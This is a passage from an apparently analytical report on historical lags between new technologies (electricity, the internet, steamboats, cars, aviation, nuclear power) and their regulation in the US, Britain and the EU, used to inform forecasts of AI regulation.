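No government directly regulated gas prices in Chicago before 1905, according to Troesken's history of the city's gas industry. The city had tried to cut them from $1.00 to $0.75 per thousand cubic feet in 1900, but a federal court ruled that it lacked the power. Illinois gave Chicago that power in 1905, and the price was $0.85 the next year. In 1913 a state commission took over regulation from the city. Troesken finds the evidence consistent with the gas companies having lobbied for the commission to escape regulation by the city.

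In the investment-protection account, electricity companies were vulnerable to city governments because they couldn't move their power stations and cables once built. A city could threaten to let in a rival unless the company paid a bribe, or force prices down when the franchise expired. Economists call the income exposed to this kind of pressure a quasi-rent. On this account, state commissions made investors more confident that they would get their money back, and customers might also gain if companies then built more.

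Two studies tested these accounts with hazard models, which here estimate how a state's characteristics changed its yearly chance of adopting a commission. *The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation* (Knittel, 2006) found that adoption was more likely in states with shortages of generating capacity, greater wealth, a smaller share of homes connected to electricity, or a lot of industry or coal mining. Knittel concluded that states were responding to the failings of the existing system and to the interests of residential customers, though the results also fit accounts based on interest groups and on contracts.

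Having fewer homes connected to electricity seems to have made regulation come sooner, which is the opposite of the pattern in the Illinois railroad vote of 1870. Perhaps people without electricity expected a commission to get them connected. The two studies are too different to settle this.

Neufeld (2008), in *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities*, compared the capture and investment-protection accounts using a discrete hazard model, which estimates the chance of adoption in each period. States with more generating capacity per person, and therefore more investment at risk, adopted regulation earlier. Neufeld judged that the data fitted the investment-protection account better than the account in which regulation created monopoly profits.

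The shortages Knittel found and the high capacity Neufeld found can coexist, because a state with many power stations can still be short of electricity if its factories need more than the stations produce. But shortages suggest that states wanted to attract new investment, whereas high capacity suggests that companies wanted to protect what they had already built.

Lyon and Wilson looked instead at what happened after states adopted regulation, using state-level figures from the electrical censuses that the US government took every five years from 1902 to 1937. Companies should have built more capacity if commissions reassured investors, but less if companies had captured the commissions, because they would have raised prices and sold less electricity. Companies invested substantially less under state regulation, so Lyon and Wilson favored the capture explanation.

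I would put less weight on this as evidence about why states acted.

A legislature could have created a commission to attract investment and then got less than it hoped for. Giberson, in *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation*, a blog post about Neufeld's article, raises two problems for the rival account. The account doesn't obviously explain why states gave companies a monopoly instead of protecting several competitors from the cities, or what stopped the states from exploiting the companies themselves. Giberson was writing from memory and says Neufeld may have answered both.

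The studies still disagree about motives, but they agree that conditions inside each state affected when it acted. Electrical technology was about equally old in every state, so its age can't explain why Massachusetts had a commission in 1887 and other states still had none thirty years later.

Local conditions don't explain everything, since 22 states acted within five years. Large power stations were spreading across the country, and Progressive Era reformers were extending government control over business. States also passed many laws on insurance and securities at about the same time.

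A forecaster relying on the technology's age would have done badly. By the end of 1905, 23 years after Pearl Street opened, two states had adopted commissions. At that rate, about 0.2% per state per year, one more state would have followed in the next decade, but 27 did. Watching how far power stations were outgrowing the cities that regulated them would have been more useful, although that is much easier to see in hindsight.

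### National control of power stations and grids

Britain had national licensing from the start, but it licensed hundreds of small local suppliers, and an 1899 law prohibited them from merging or supplying customers outside their areas. The UK Parliament (1909) partly relaxed these limits by letting suppliers sell electricity in bulk and cooperate with one another. It also required the Board of Trade's consent for new power stations. In 1919 Parliament created the Electricity Commissioners to "promote, regulate and supervise" supply, but they had to rely mostly on persuading local suppliers to combine.

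The Electricity (Supply) Act of 1926 went further by creating the Central Electricity Board, a public corporation, to build a national grid. The Board chose which power stations would feed the grid and took electricity from the most efficient ones first. Britain had fallen behind the United States, where larger stations made electricity cheaper, and by one account it caught up within nine years. The government acted because of the cost of a fragmented industry, and the safety fears of the 1880s had little to do with it.

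In the United States, Congress first dealt with water power. The Federal Water Power Act of 1920 created the Federal Power Commission, initially made up of three cabinet secretaries, to license hydroelectric dams on navigable rivers and federal land. The Act barely regulated companies that burned coal, which produced most of the country's electricity.

In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that Rhode Island could not regulate the price at which a local company sold electricity to a utility in Massachusetts, which left a gap much like the one the Wabash decision had left in railroad regulation. Congress had passed a law within four months of Wabash, but this time it took eight years. In the meantime, holding companies that owned local utilities in many states grew very large, and when Insull's group collapsed in 1932, its investors lost heavily.

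The Public Utility Act of 1935 gave the Federal Power Commission authority over interstate transmission and wholesale prices. It also let the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, break up sprawling holding companies. States kept control of local networks and household prices. Boyd and Carlson (2019) write that this division of powers still shapes American electricity regulation, with states using quite different models.

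### Lessons drawn for AI

In April 2022, two writers on AI governance spent about two weeks studying this history for lessons about AI. They drew mainly on early American electrification and the nationalisation of British electricity supply. They published their work as a draft and asked readers to take it "with a lot of salt" because neither had a background in history. One of them thought it more likely than not that the draft contained an important error.

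Their main lesson is that accidents create brief opportunities to regulate, and that the first well-known AI disasters probably will too. They worry that a hurried law might target one company or one type of model and miss the general cause. Other people will also use these opportunities. After the New York deaths, Edison, whose company sold direct current, called for a ban on the alternating current his competitors used, and gas companies encouraged the public's fear of electric wires.

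They also found the history encouraging. Insurers set electrical safety standards before governments did, so AI rules need not begin with legislatures. Early experts had a lasting influence on standards. Britain's grid shows that public control can help a technology spread. Household meters and fuses show that people will accept monitoring and hard limits on a resource, which might make it easier to argue for monitoring the computing power used for AI.

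The warning about errors was sensible. The draft attributes New York's order to bury wires to accidents, but the law dates from 1884, several years before the best-known deaths. It says Parliament asked the Society of Telegraph Engineers for the 1882 wiring rules, but the IET says the society's own council appointed the committee that wrote them. It also dates public ownership of local electricity distribution to around 1928, but Parliament nationalised the industry about twenty years later, under an Act of 1947.

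Accidents seem to have sped up enforcement in New York, but they are a poor explanation for when either Britain or the United States legislated nationally. According to the draft, Britain had no run of accidents as prominent as New York's, yet it passed a national law 38 years before the United States did. The lesson about insurers is much better supported.

The draft doesn't forecast a date for AI regulation, but it predicts that AI will spread faster than electricity did, because running a trained model costs far less than training it and because AI may speed up its own development. If that is right, the lags for electricity are probably too long to apply directly to AI.

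### The lags

Britain reached the first two stages with the 1882 Act, which put duties on suppliers and let the Board of Trade license them and set conditions. The best date for a full national regime is probably 1926, when national control first extended to how power stations and long-distance lines operated. Using 1919, when the Electricity Commissioners were created, would shorten the lag from 44 years to 37.

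The American dates need more judgement. The 1920 Act covered only water power, but it was a national statute that placed duties on companies generating electricity, and it created a permanent commission to license them. If the law must cover the ordinary coal-fired industry, the dates for the statute and the regulator both move to 1935. That year is also the best choice for a full national regime, if such a regime can leave household prices to the states. On a stricter definition, the United States still doesn't have one and is a censored case at 144 years.

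State regulation came sooner than federal regulation. Massachusetts had its commission after five years, and half the states had one after about thirty.

| Stage | Britain | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|
| First dedicated law | 1882 (0 years) | 1920 (38 years) |
| Standing regulator | 1882 (0 years) | 1920 (38 years) |
| Full national regime | 1926 (44 years) | 1935 (53 years) |

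## The internet, where early law limited liability

The public could buy internet access from around 1989, and Congress passed a law about the internet in 1996. The part still in force mostly protects companies from lawsuits. The United States imposed duties on internet companies later and piecemeal. The European Union, Britain and Australia did not write broad rules for online platforms that carry other people's posts, such as Facebook and YouTube, until the 2020s.

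### Three more start dates

The World, a small Massachusetts company, sold dial-up access, which connected a home computer to the internet over a telephone line. Its founder, Shein (1994), wrote on a mailing list that the service started in November 1989 and offered interactive connections to the general public around January 1990. Shein was not a neutral source, because the message was rebutting a claim that a rival, Netcom, had come first. But a timeline from the Council on Foreign Relations also implies that the first commercial dial-up provider appeared in 1989, and Shein's dates are probably wrong by no more than a year.

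One could also start with the network itself, in late 1969, when the military research network ARPANET began with four computers, according to *Birth of the Commercial Internet*, a history by the US National Science Foundation. Or one could start when the internet became fully commercial. The foundation ran NSFNET, the main American backbone, and closed it as commercial services expanded. Harris and Gerich (1996), in *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service*, date the final shutdown to 30 April 1995.

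| Start date | Years to the first US internet law (1996) | Years to the US children's privacy law (1998) | Years to the EU's data protection regulation (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969: ARPANET | 27 | 29 | 47 |
| 1989: first dial-up sales | 7 | 9 | 27 |
| 1995: NSFNET closes | 1 | 3 | 21 |

1995 is a better starting date for the internet than 1869 is for American railroads, because very few people were online in 1989. NSFNET connected about 2,000 computers in 1986 and more than two million by 1993, and about 40 million people were using the internet by 1996. But 1995, like 1869, stands out only in hindsight.

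A forecaster who counts from a research milestone for the internet, in 1969, should do the same for AI. The children's privacy law came 29 years after that milestone. Counting 29 years from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 would predict an AI law in 1985.

### A ban on speech and a shield for companies

The Telecommunications Act, which President Bill Clinton signed on 8 February 1996, was mostly about competition between telephone, cable and broadcasting companies, but one part of it, the Communications Decency Act, dealt directly with the internet. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) says the Act did not address the emerging internet, which is fair for most of the Act but not for that part. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the communications regulator, implemented the Act through more than 100 rulemakings and other actions.

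The Decency Act made it a crime to send "indecent" messages to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" sexual material where a minor could see it. The penalty was up to two years in jail, a $250,000 fine or both, according to the ACLU, the civil liberties group that challenged the law. The Act mainly restricted people who posted material, and it exempted companies that only provided a connection.

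Section 230 of the same Act bars courts from treating a website or internet provider as the publisher of something another person posted. If a user defames someone on a forum, the victim can sue the user but generally not the forum. Companies also aren't liable for removing, in good faith, posts they consider objectionable, and states may not enforce laws that conflict with the section. Congress also stated in the text a policy of keeping the market for internet services "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

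The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains that the law leaves companies responsible for information they develop themselves and for activities unrelated to other people's content. Section 230 has never blocked federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for some sex trafficking cases.

In *Reno v. ACLU*, decided on 26 June 1997, the Supreme Court (1997) held that the "indecent" and "patently offensive" provisions violated the First Amendment because they suppressed a great deal of speech that adults had a right to exchange. The government had relied on earlier rulings that let it restrict what radio stations broadcast, but the Court found that the reasons for regulating broadcasting, such as the scarcity of frequencies, did not apply online. The ruling left in place the ban on sending obscene material to minors,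 and it did not address Section 230, which was not at issue.

The problem was partly technical. The trial court had found that there was no effective way to check the age of people using email or chat rooms, and that most non-commercial websites could not afford to check their visitors' ages. In June 2025, twenty-eight years later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages.

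### Self-regulation, with an exception for children

The Clinton administration set out its policy in the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* in July 1997, five days after the ruling. The administration wanted the private sector to lead, governments to avoid undue restrictions on online business, and any necessary laws to be simple and minimal. On privacy, it asked companies to regulate themselves and said it would reconsider if they failed. The Framework had no legal force, but it is good evidence that the federal government deliberately held back from regulating.

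Congress made an exception for children in October 1998 with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The law applies to websites and online services aimed at children under 13, and to others that know a particular user is under 13. They have to explain what data they collect and get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting it. Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the general consumer protection agency, to write the detailed rules, which took effect in April 2000.

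The spending law included two other measures on children. One required internet providers to tell new customers that parental control software was available, a light duty that Congress placed in Section 230 itself. The other revived the 1996 ban but applied it only to commercial websites that showed minors harmful material, with penalties of up to $50,000 in fines and six months in prison. Courts blocked it before it took effect, and the litigation ended in January 2009.

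### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should carry all lawful traffic without blocking it, slowing it down or charging for priority. The FCC has been trying to regulate this since 2005, but its powers depend on how the law classifies broadband. It can regulate providers of a "telecommunications service" much like telephone companies, but has little power over an "information service". Congress defined both terms in 1996 but has never settled which one covers broadband.

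In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC had no authority to stop the cable company Comcast from slowing down file-sharing. The FCC adopted formal rules that December, and the court threw most of them out in 2014. The FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, and this time the court upheld the rules. Under a new president, the FCC repealed them in December 2017. It voted to restore them in April 2024, but another appeals court suspended them before they took effect and struck them down in January 2025.

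A forecaster could therefore date US net neutrality regulation to 2010 or 2015, or decide that it hasn't happened yet. Railway and electricity regulation also had reversals, such as the repeal of Granger laws, but state legislatures made most of them. With net neutrality, a single federal agency reversed its rules when the presidency changed hands, because Congress never decided the question. The EU adopted net neutrality rules in 2015 and has kept them.

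### The missing privacy law

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. In May 2000, eleven years after the first dial-up sales, a narrow majority of the FTC concluded that self-regulation was not protecting people's privacy online and asked Congress to legislate. Ignorance of the harms, which is how Collingridge explains delay, can't account for the twenty-six years since that warning.

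States have acted instead. California passed the first broad state privacy law in 2018, and nearly half the states had one by 2026, according to Solove (2026), *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*. These laws also cover companies outside the state that do business there or collect its residents' data, which may partly explain why Congress has been slow to act. For most large companies, they leave no gap like the one the Wabash decision opened in railroad regulation, although they don't protect residents of states without such a law.

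House Republicans wrote the latest federal proposal, the SECURE Data Act. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that the bill would let people delete or correct their personal data and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. It would also override state laws on the same subjects. Supporters want a single national standard to replace 22 state ones, while Democrats object that the bill would cancel stronger protections in states such as California and Maryland. The bill gives individuals no right to sue, leaving enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general.

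The bill has not broken the deadlock. Quinlan (2026) reports in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* that in September experts thought a federal privacy law was highly unlikely in 2026, given the midterm elections and Congress's other priorities. In November, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, was still reporting on the growth of state rules, according to Jones (2026) in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*.

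### Europe, Britain and Australia

The EU's first internet law, the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, also limited liability. It protected companies that host other people's content, as long as they did not know the content was illegal and removed it promptly once they found out. It imposed modest duties, such as publishing the company's name and address and labelling advertisements. Member states had until January 2002 to write the directive into their own laws.

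Stronger rules took much longer. The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation in January 2012, the EU adopted it in April 2016, and companies had to comply from May 2018, more than six years after the proposal. The regulation requires a legal basis for using anyone's personal data. National data protection authorities can inspect companies and fine them up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

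The Digital Services Act followed in October 2022. Platforms must give users a way to report illegal content and must explain their decisions to remove posts. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, reduce them, and submit to independent audits. The European Commission supervises these largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Act kept the liability protection of 2000 alongside these new duties.

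Britain passed its Online Safety Act in October 2023. It requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and to protect children from harmful material. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine platforms up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher.

Australia legislated on online content as early as 1999. Its parliament set a minimum age for social media in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced the bill. Since December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. In the United States, a House subcommittee considered a similar ban but removed it from a bill in September 2026. The sponsor, Erin Houchin, wanted to "legislate where consensus exists", according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids' social media ban for data consent mandate*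 (2026).

The European, British and Australian platform laws came 33 to 35 years after the first dial-up sales. But these laws arguably regulate social media, a newer technology that runs on the internet, and they came only 16 to 18 years after Facebook opened to the general public in 2006. A general-purpose technology keeps producing new applications, and the lag can be counted from the start of each one.

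### First law or first duty

The internet is harder to code than railways or electricity because the first law and the first lasting duty came from different statutes. A forecaster who uses the first internet law passed by Congress gets a date of 1996, a lag of seven years. But that law's duties fell mainly on speakers, and the courts never let the government enforce the parts that the Supreme Court struck down. Section 230, the part that survived for companies, removed a legal risk for them.

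The children's privacy law of 1998 is therefore the better choice for the first dedicated law, which gives a lag of nine years. The choice matters even though the two laws are only two years apart, because a forecaster who counted the 1996 law as early regulation would conclude that Congress moved quickly to control the industry, when Congress's most durable decision was to protect it.

The US regulator is harder to date. The FTC has had power to write rules for children's websites, a small part of the internet, since 1998. This report counts the Federal Power Commission as a standing regulator for electricity from 1920, when it could license only water power, so by the same standard the FTC should count from 1998. If the regulator must cover ordinary online business, the United States still has none after 37 years.

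For the EU, a reasonable date for a standing regulator is 2016, when it adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, though that law also covers offline companies. A 1995 directive had already required national data protection authorities, but the EU wrote it before most Europeans were online. Using the net neutrality rules of 2015 instead would shorten the lag by a year, and counting only a regulator for platforms would move the date to 2022.

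### Restraint as a policy that worked

Many Americans regard the light regulation of the early internet as a success. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Section 230* (2025) argues that Congress understood people's speech would thrive only if the law protected the services that carry it, from email to Reddit. Graves's *The Governance of American Innovation* describes a broader approach, Thierer's "permissionless innovation", in which companies may try new things without asking and the government mostly punishes harm afterwards.

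This reading implies that governments should wait for specific harms before regulating, and that any early statute should protect companies from lawsuits and conflicting state rules. It also implies that American lawmakers will probably be slow to impose legal duties on the next new industry if they believe that restraint built the internet industry.

It is hard to show that legal restraint caused the success of American internet companies, because Section 230 was only one of several conditions that favoured them. The government had paid for the early networks, and FCC rules required telephone companies to carry dial-up calls. Brookings credits open standards and open access to networks for the rise of Google and Facebook, and that access depended partly on regulation. The EU adopted its own limits on liability in 2000 and produced few companies of that size.

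The restraint was also less deliberate than its admirers suggest. Congress voted in 1996 and 1998 to punish people for what they published online, and the courts stopped it both times. Graves uses the original Decency Act as an example of the heavy-handed policy that weak institutions adopt in a panic. A forecaster of AI legislation should probably count both votes as attempts to regulate, even though neither succeeded.

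### Restraint as a mistake

Critics of early internet policy say it left the public to bear the harms companies caused. Brookings compares platforms to industrial polluters, citing lost privacy, misinformation and harm to children.

Some lawmakers now want to undo Section 230. Harriet Hageman, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced a bill to make it expire, calling the law a case of "good ideas with unintended consequences" in *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* (2025). In 2026 a California State Assembly paper supported a bipartisan resolution asking Congress to phase out Section 230 over two years.

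The critics draw two lessons about timing. Brookings wants an expert agency in place while a technology is still changing, with the power to stop dominant companies from shutting out rivals. Hageman objects that Congress granted a broad protection with no expiry date, so nothing forced lawmakers to reconsider it. Some people now also cite regret over social media as a reason to regulate AI early.

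Critics may be blaming the wrong law, though. Public Knowledge's *Assessing Section 230 Reform Proposals in the 119th Congress* says that many reform bills are based on a misunderstanding of what the section does. *On Its 30th Birthday, Section 230 Remains The Lynchpin For Users’ Speech*, a 2026 essay, argues that repeal would not stop companies from tracking people and would strengthen the largest platforms. It also criticizes the bills for not specifying what should replace the liability protection. The defenders seem right about privacy, because Section 230 does not stop Congress from passing a privacy law.

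Regret over Section 230 has also not reliably predicted when Congress will act, partly because the two parties regret different things. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how their views diverged. In 2015 about three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans thought technology companies were good for the country. Since then, Democrats have mostly wanted platforms to remove more harmful content, while Republicans have accused them of removing too much conservative speech. Both parties can therefore support changing Section 230 without agreeing on a bill. The 2018 sex trafficking exception remains the only substantial cut Congress has made to the law's liability shield.

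Many recent bills leave Section 230 alone and put new duties on platforms, according to the legal site Lawfare. In June 2026, the House passed a package of children's online safety measures by 267 votes to 117. The package would require platforms to adopt reasonable policies against harms such as violence and sexual abuse. But the House left out a general duty of care that senators consider essential, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. The Senate had not taken up the package by the start of September.

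Courts and state attorneys general have moved faster than Congress. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not protect companies from being sued. Masnick and Beadon argue in *section 230*, on the website Techdirt, that the ruling removes the law's most useful protection, the early dismissal of weak cases. Later that month Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled with state attorneys general and agreed to introduce age checks and time limits for young users. A count of federal statutes would include neither event.

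### The lags

The American lags for the first two stages run from 1989 to 1998. The children's privacy law is the only federal law that clearly meets the definitions. The United States has no full national regime, because no federal rules cover platforms or personal data in general. The EU's full regime dates from the Digital Services Act of 2022, or from 2024 if counted from when the Act began to apply to all platforms.

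The European lags also start in 1989, so that they are comparable. Cheap dial-up access went on sale in 1992 in Britain, then a member state, and counting from that year would shorten the lags by three years.

| Stage | United States (federal) | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Liability shield (recorded separately) | 1996 (7 years) | 2000 (11 years) |
| First dedicated law | 1998 (9 years) | 2000 (11 years) |
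| Standing regulator | 1998 (9 years), children's data only | 2016 (27 years) |
| Full national regime | None by 2026 (censored at 37 years) | 2022 (33 years) |

On these figures, the United States regulated the internet before the EU did. The American dates are early because a law about children's data was enough to count as regulation. The censored entry in the last row is closer to most companies' experience.

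## Why some technologies were regulated within a few years and others after decades

Parliament passed an electricity law in the year Edison's company began selling power in London, while American railroads carried passengers for fifty-seven years before Congress regulated them. Railways, electricity and the internet are too few cases to show what determines when a technology is regulated. Steamboats, aviation, radio, cars, medicines and nuclear energy provide more American examples, and Victorian Britain's limits on steam-powered road vehicles provide an unusual one. Few of these additional examples are general-purpose technologies. All of them were also eventually regulated by law, so they provide no evidence about technologies that legislatures left alone.

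### Seven more histories

Robert Fulton began carrying passengers by steamboat between New York and Albany in 1807. Congress first regulated steamboats in 1838, when it required owners to have hulls and boilers inspected. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, who earned $5 from the owner for each inspection and had no standard to apply. An 1852 Act was much stricter for passenger boats. Inspectors had to test every boiler each year at one and a half times its working pressure, and they began licensing pilots and engineers. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the system (Stein, 1992, *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*), so 1852 is a reasonable date for the start of a standing regulator. A third Act, in 1871, put a single national service in charge and let inspectors limit the number of passengers.

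The first scheduled airline flew passengers across Tampa Bay, Florida, in 1914, eleven years after the Wright brothers' first flight. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and write traffic rules.

After the Titanic sank in 1912, the US Congress required radio operators to hold licences, mainly with ships' wireless telegraphs in mind. That law still applied when regular radio broadcasting began in the United States in 1920. The Radio Act of 1927 created a commission that could decide who broadcast and on which frequency.

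American companies began selling cars in 1896. States and cities set speed limits and licensed drivers, but no federal law covered the safety of the car itself until 1966, when Congress created an agency to set standards for manufacturers. The delay for medicines is harder to measure because people have sold them for centuries. Congress banned false labels on drugs in 1906, and in 1938 it required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In contrast to cars, Congress put nuclear energy under a federal commission in 1946, eleven years before the first full-scale American nuclear power station began supplying electricity.

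In Britain, an Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote it for steam traction engines, which could weigh fourteen tons. Petrol cars went on sale two decades later and fell under the same speed limits until Parliament exempted light vehicles in 1896. A forecaster who measured the delay from the first petrol car would therefore find that regulation came about twenty years before the technology.

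| Technology (United States) | First regular public service | First dedicated law | Standing regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 1807 | 1838 (31 years) | 1852 (45 years) |
| Cars | 1896 | 1966 (70 years) | 1966 (70 years) |
| Aviation | 1914 | 1926 (12 years) | 1926 (12 years) |
| Radio broadcasting | 1920 | 1927 (7 years) | 1927 (7 years) |
| Nuclear power | 1957 | 1946 (11 years before) | 1946 (11 years before) |

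Counting aviation from 1903 would nearly double its lag before regulation, to 23 years. Full national regulation took longer in at least two cases. It came to steamboats in 1871, after 64 years, and arguably to aviation only in 1938, when Congress added control over fares and routes.

### Disasters

Disasters can appear to determine when a technology is regulated, as with the steamboat Act of 1852. On 28 July that year, the Henry Clay caught fire on the Hudson after racing a rival boat. It was carrying about 500 passengers and had two lifeboats, and at least seventy people died. Congress passed the Act thirty-three days later.

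The US drug law of 1938 came about in a similar way. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing its safety. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children, and Congress passed the law within a year.

In both cases, the campaign for a law began before the disaster. *H. R. 254*, a U.S. House bill to add to the 1838 steamboat Act, dates from February 1848, more than four years before the Henry Clay burned. Senators had been working on a new drug law since 1933. In 1838, too, the Senate had already passed a steamboat bill when the Moselle exploded at Cincinnati in April, killing about 150 people. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, credit that explosion with getting the House to act. Disasters seem to have pushed through legislation that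 was already under way, as the Wabash decision may have done for railroads.

Other disasters had no such effect:

| Steamboat accident | Deaths | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Aetna, 1824 | 13 | A House bill on high-pressure boilers died |
| Helen McGregor, 1830 | about 60 | Paid for research; a bill failed in 1832 |
| Moselle, April 1838 | about 150 | Passed an Act in July 1838 |
| Henry Clay, July 1852 | at least 70 | Passed an Act in August 1852 |
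| Sultana, April 1865 | an estimated 1,700 | Passed an Act in 1871 |

Only two of the five accidents led to a law within a year. The first two Acts each came within three months of a famous accident, so someone who looks only at the laws may conclude that accidents cause them. But the share of laws that came soon after an accident is different from the share of accidents that were soon followed by a law. A forecaster needs the second figure, because after an accident nobody yet knows whether a law is coming.

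For steamboats, the time between a fatal accident and the law that followed it is close to useless as a measure, because boilers exploded so often. Langlois and colleagues estimated the rate of boiler deaths on the Mississippi and its tributaries for each year from 1825 to 1860, and there were deaths in every year. Whenever Congress passed an Act, there would have been a fatal explosion not long before.

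Total deaths are a fairer test, though. Multiplying the death rates by the estimated miles people travelled gives about 280 deaths in 1838, 255 in 1850 and 240 in 1852, the three worst of the 36 years. No other year reached 160. Congress legislated in two of those three years and in none of the other 33. This is decent evidence that disasters affect when Congress legislates, but it rests on two laws, and Congress passed nothing in 1850 despite a worse toll than in 1852.

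The total number of deaths seems to have mattered more than the risk to each passenger. Traffic had more than tripled since 1838, and by 1852 the death rate per mile was about a quarter of what it had been. (An encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, says that seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the Act. That is hard to reconcile with 240 deaths on the western rivers in the whole year, unless most of the explosions happened elsewhere or the count includes other kinds of accident.)

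Earlier explosions did not lead to regulation because many Democrats thought that federal safety rules would violate owners' property rights, and because nobody knew why boilers burst. After the Helen McGregor explosion, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out, in what may have been the first federal research grant. Its team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler could turn into explosive hydrogen. The work took until 1836. This was the ignorance that Collingridge described, and a disaster could not quickly remedy it.

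The explosion of the Sultana in 1865 was the deadliest steamboat disaster in US history, but Congress took nearly six years to respond. The boat had a badly repaired boiler and was carrying more than 2,400 people, including Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. One possible reason for the delay is that its operators were already breaking the law. The accident showed that enforcement was poor, which the 1871 Act tried to fix, but it revealed no obvious gap in the law for Congress to fill. It also happened twelve days after Abraham Lincoln's death, when the country was preoccupied with other events.

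The disaster explanation does not fit cars well, because no single crash kills enough people to shock a country. According to figures reproduced by Langlois and colleagues, American road deaths per mile fell by about two-thirds between the mid-1920s and 1957, but Congress still passed safety legislation in 1966. The trigger was a scandal, which a forecaster watching only for crashes would have missed. The campaigner Ralph Nader had published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in which he accused manufacturers of neglecting safety, and General Motors admitted hiring detectives to investigate him.

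### When the government owns the technology

The government explanation fits nuclear energy well. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and the related technical information. According to Vermeer's 2024 study for the research organisation RAND, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, the Act also prohibited sharing information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy. There was no private nuclear industry to object. Congress mainly had to decide which part of the government would control what the army had built during the war, and it chose a civilian agency.

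But the United States government has owned or paid for other technologies without regulating them early. It funded ARPANET and NSFNET, then handed the internet over to companies with few rules. The navy took over the country's radio stations in 1917 and wanted to keep control after the war, but Congress refused and did not pass a broadcasting law until 1927. Encryption also began as a government technology. Vermeer writes that officials relied on export controls to contain it but could not stop the software from spreading. Government ownership appears to lead to an early law only when the government intends to keep the technology, so it helps predict regulation only if that intention can be known in advance.

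A government can also impose rules through its funding, without a statute. In the 1970s leading biologists voluntarily stopped some genetic engineering experiments because they feared that altered microbes might cause cancer. About 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed that research should resume with restrictions. American guidelines included much of what the meeting recommended, and the National Institutes of Health could require laboratories to follow the guidelines as a condition of its grants.

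Early regulation of nuclear energy was not especially strict. After Congress allowed private companies to run reactors in 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate the industry until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. If a standing regulator has to be independent of the industry's promoters, nuclear energy went without one for 28 years, from 1946 to 1974.

### Firms that want rules

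Several of these industries asked for regulation, though companies often resist it. Before 1852, western steamboat owners wanted the inspection system changed, partly because they were paying for it. The 1852 Act moved the cost to the government. Owners also pushed for the licensing of engineers, perhaps because it spared them from competing with rivals who hired cheap, unqualified engineers. At their urging, Congress dropped an 1838 rule that treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence. East coast shipowners tended to oppose the bill.

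The big Chicago meatpackers fought federal inspection until 1906, when the novelist Upton Sinclair described their plants in *The Jungle* and customers lost confidence in them. They then backed an inspection law on condition that taxpayers paid for the inspections. Aircraft manufacturers and early airlines lobbied for federal safety rules in the 1920s because they thought the public would not fly without them. Broadcasters wanted a licensing law because their signals were interfering with one another.

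These companies all wanted something that only a government could supply, such as a believable safety inspection or an exclusive frequency. Britain's early electricity suppliers also needed permission to dig up the streets, and its railways needed powers to buy land. Car manufacturers needed much less. States built the roads, and according to Mashaw and Harfst's history of American car safety regulation, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, people in 1966 generally assumed that safety did not sell cars. The industry had no reason to ask for a federal standard, and it went seventy years without one. Whether an industry needs something from government seems to me a better guide to the timing of regulation than disasters are.

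Rivals can also get a new technology restricted. In Britain, horse-carriage businesses and railway companies lobbied for strict limits on road locomotives. They succeeded early because they were already rich and organised, while the car industry did not exist yet.

It is too easy to make this explanation fit. Almost every law pleases somebody, so a historian who knows the outcome can usually find a group that wanted it. Studies of American electricity commissions had far better data than any comparison across technologies, but they still reached different conclusions about whether states were serving customers, investors or utilities. A forecaster can check in advance only whether the leading companies need anything from a government that they can't get from the market.

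Industry resistance can also make the date a regulator was created a poor guide to how strictly it regulates. The table above lists cars as having a standing regulator from 1966, when Congress created an agency that set out to force manufacturers to adopt safety technology they did not want. Manufacturers sued, courts struck down important rules, and by the mid-1980s the agency had largely given up writing new ones and was recalling defective cars instead. Mashaw and Harfst find that its more recent rules mostly require equipment that manufacturers were already fitting. They conclude that deferring to the industry may well have led to more deaths, as the long fight over airbags showed.

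### Older law that already applies

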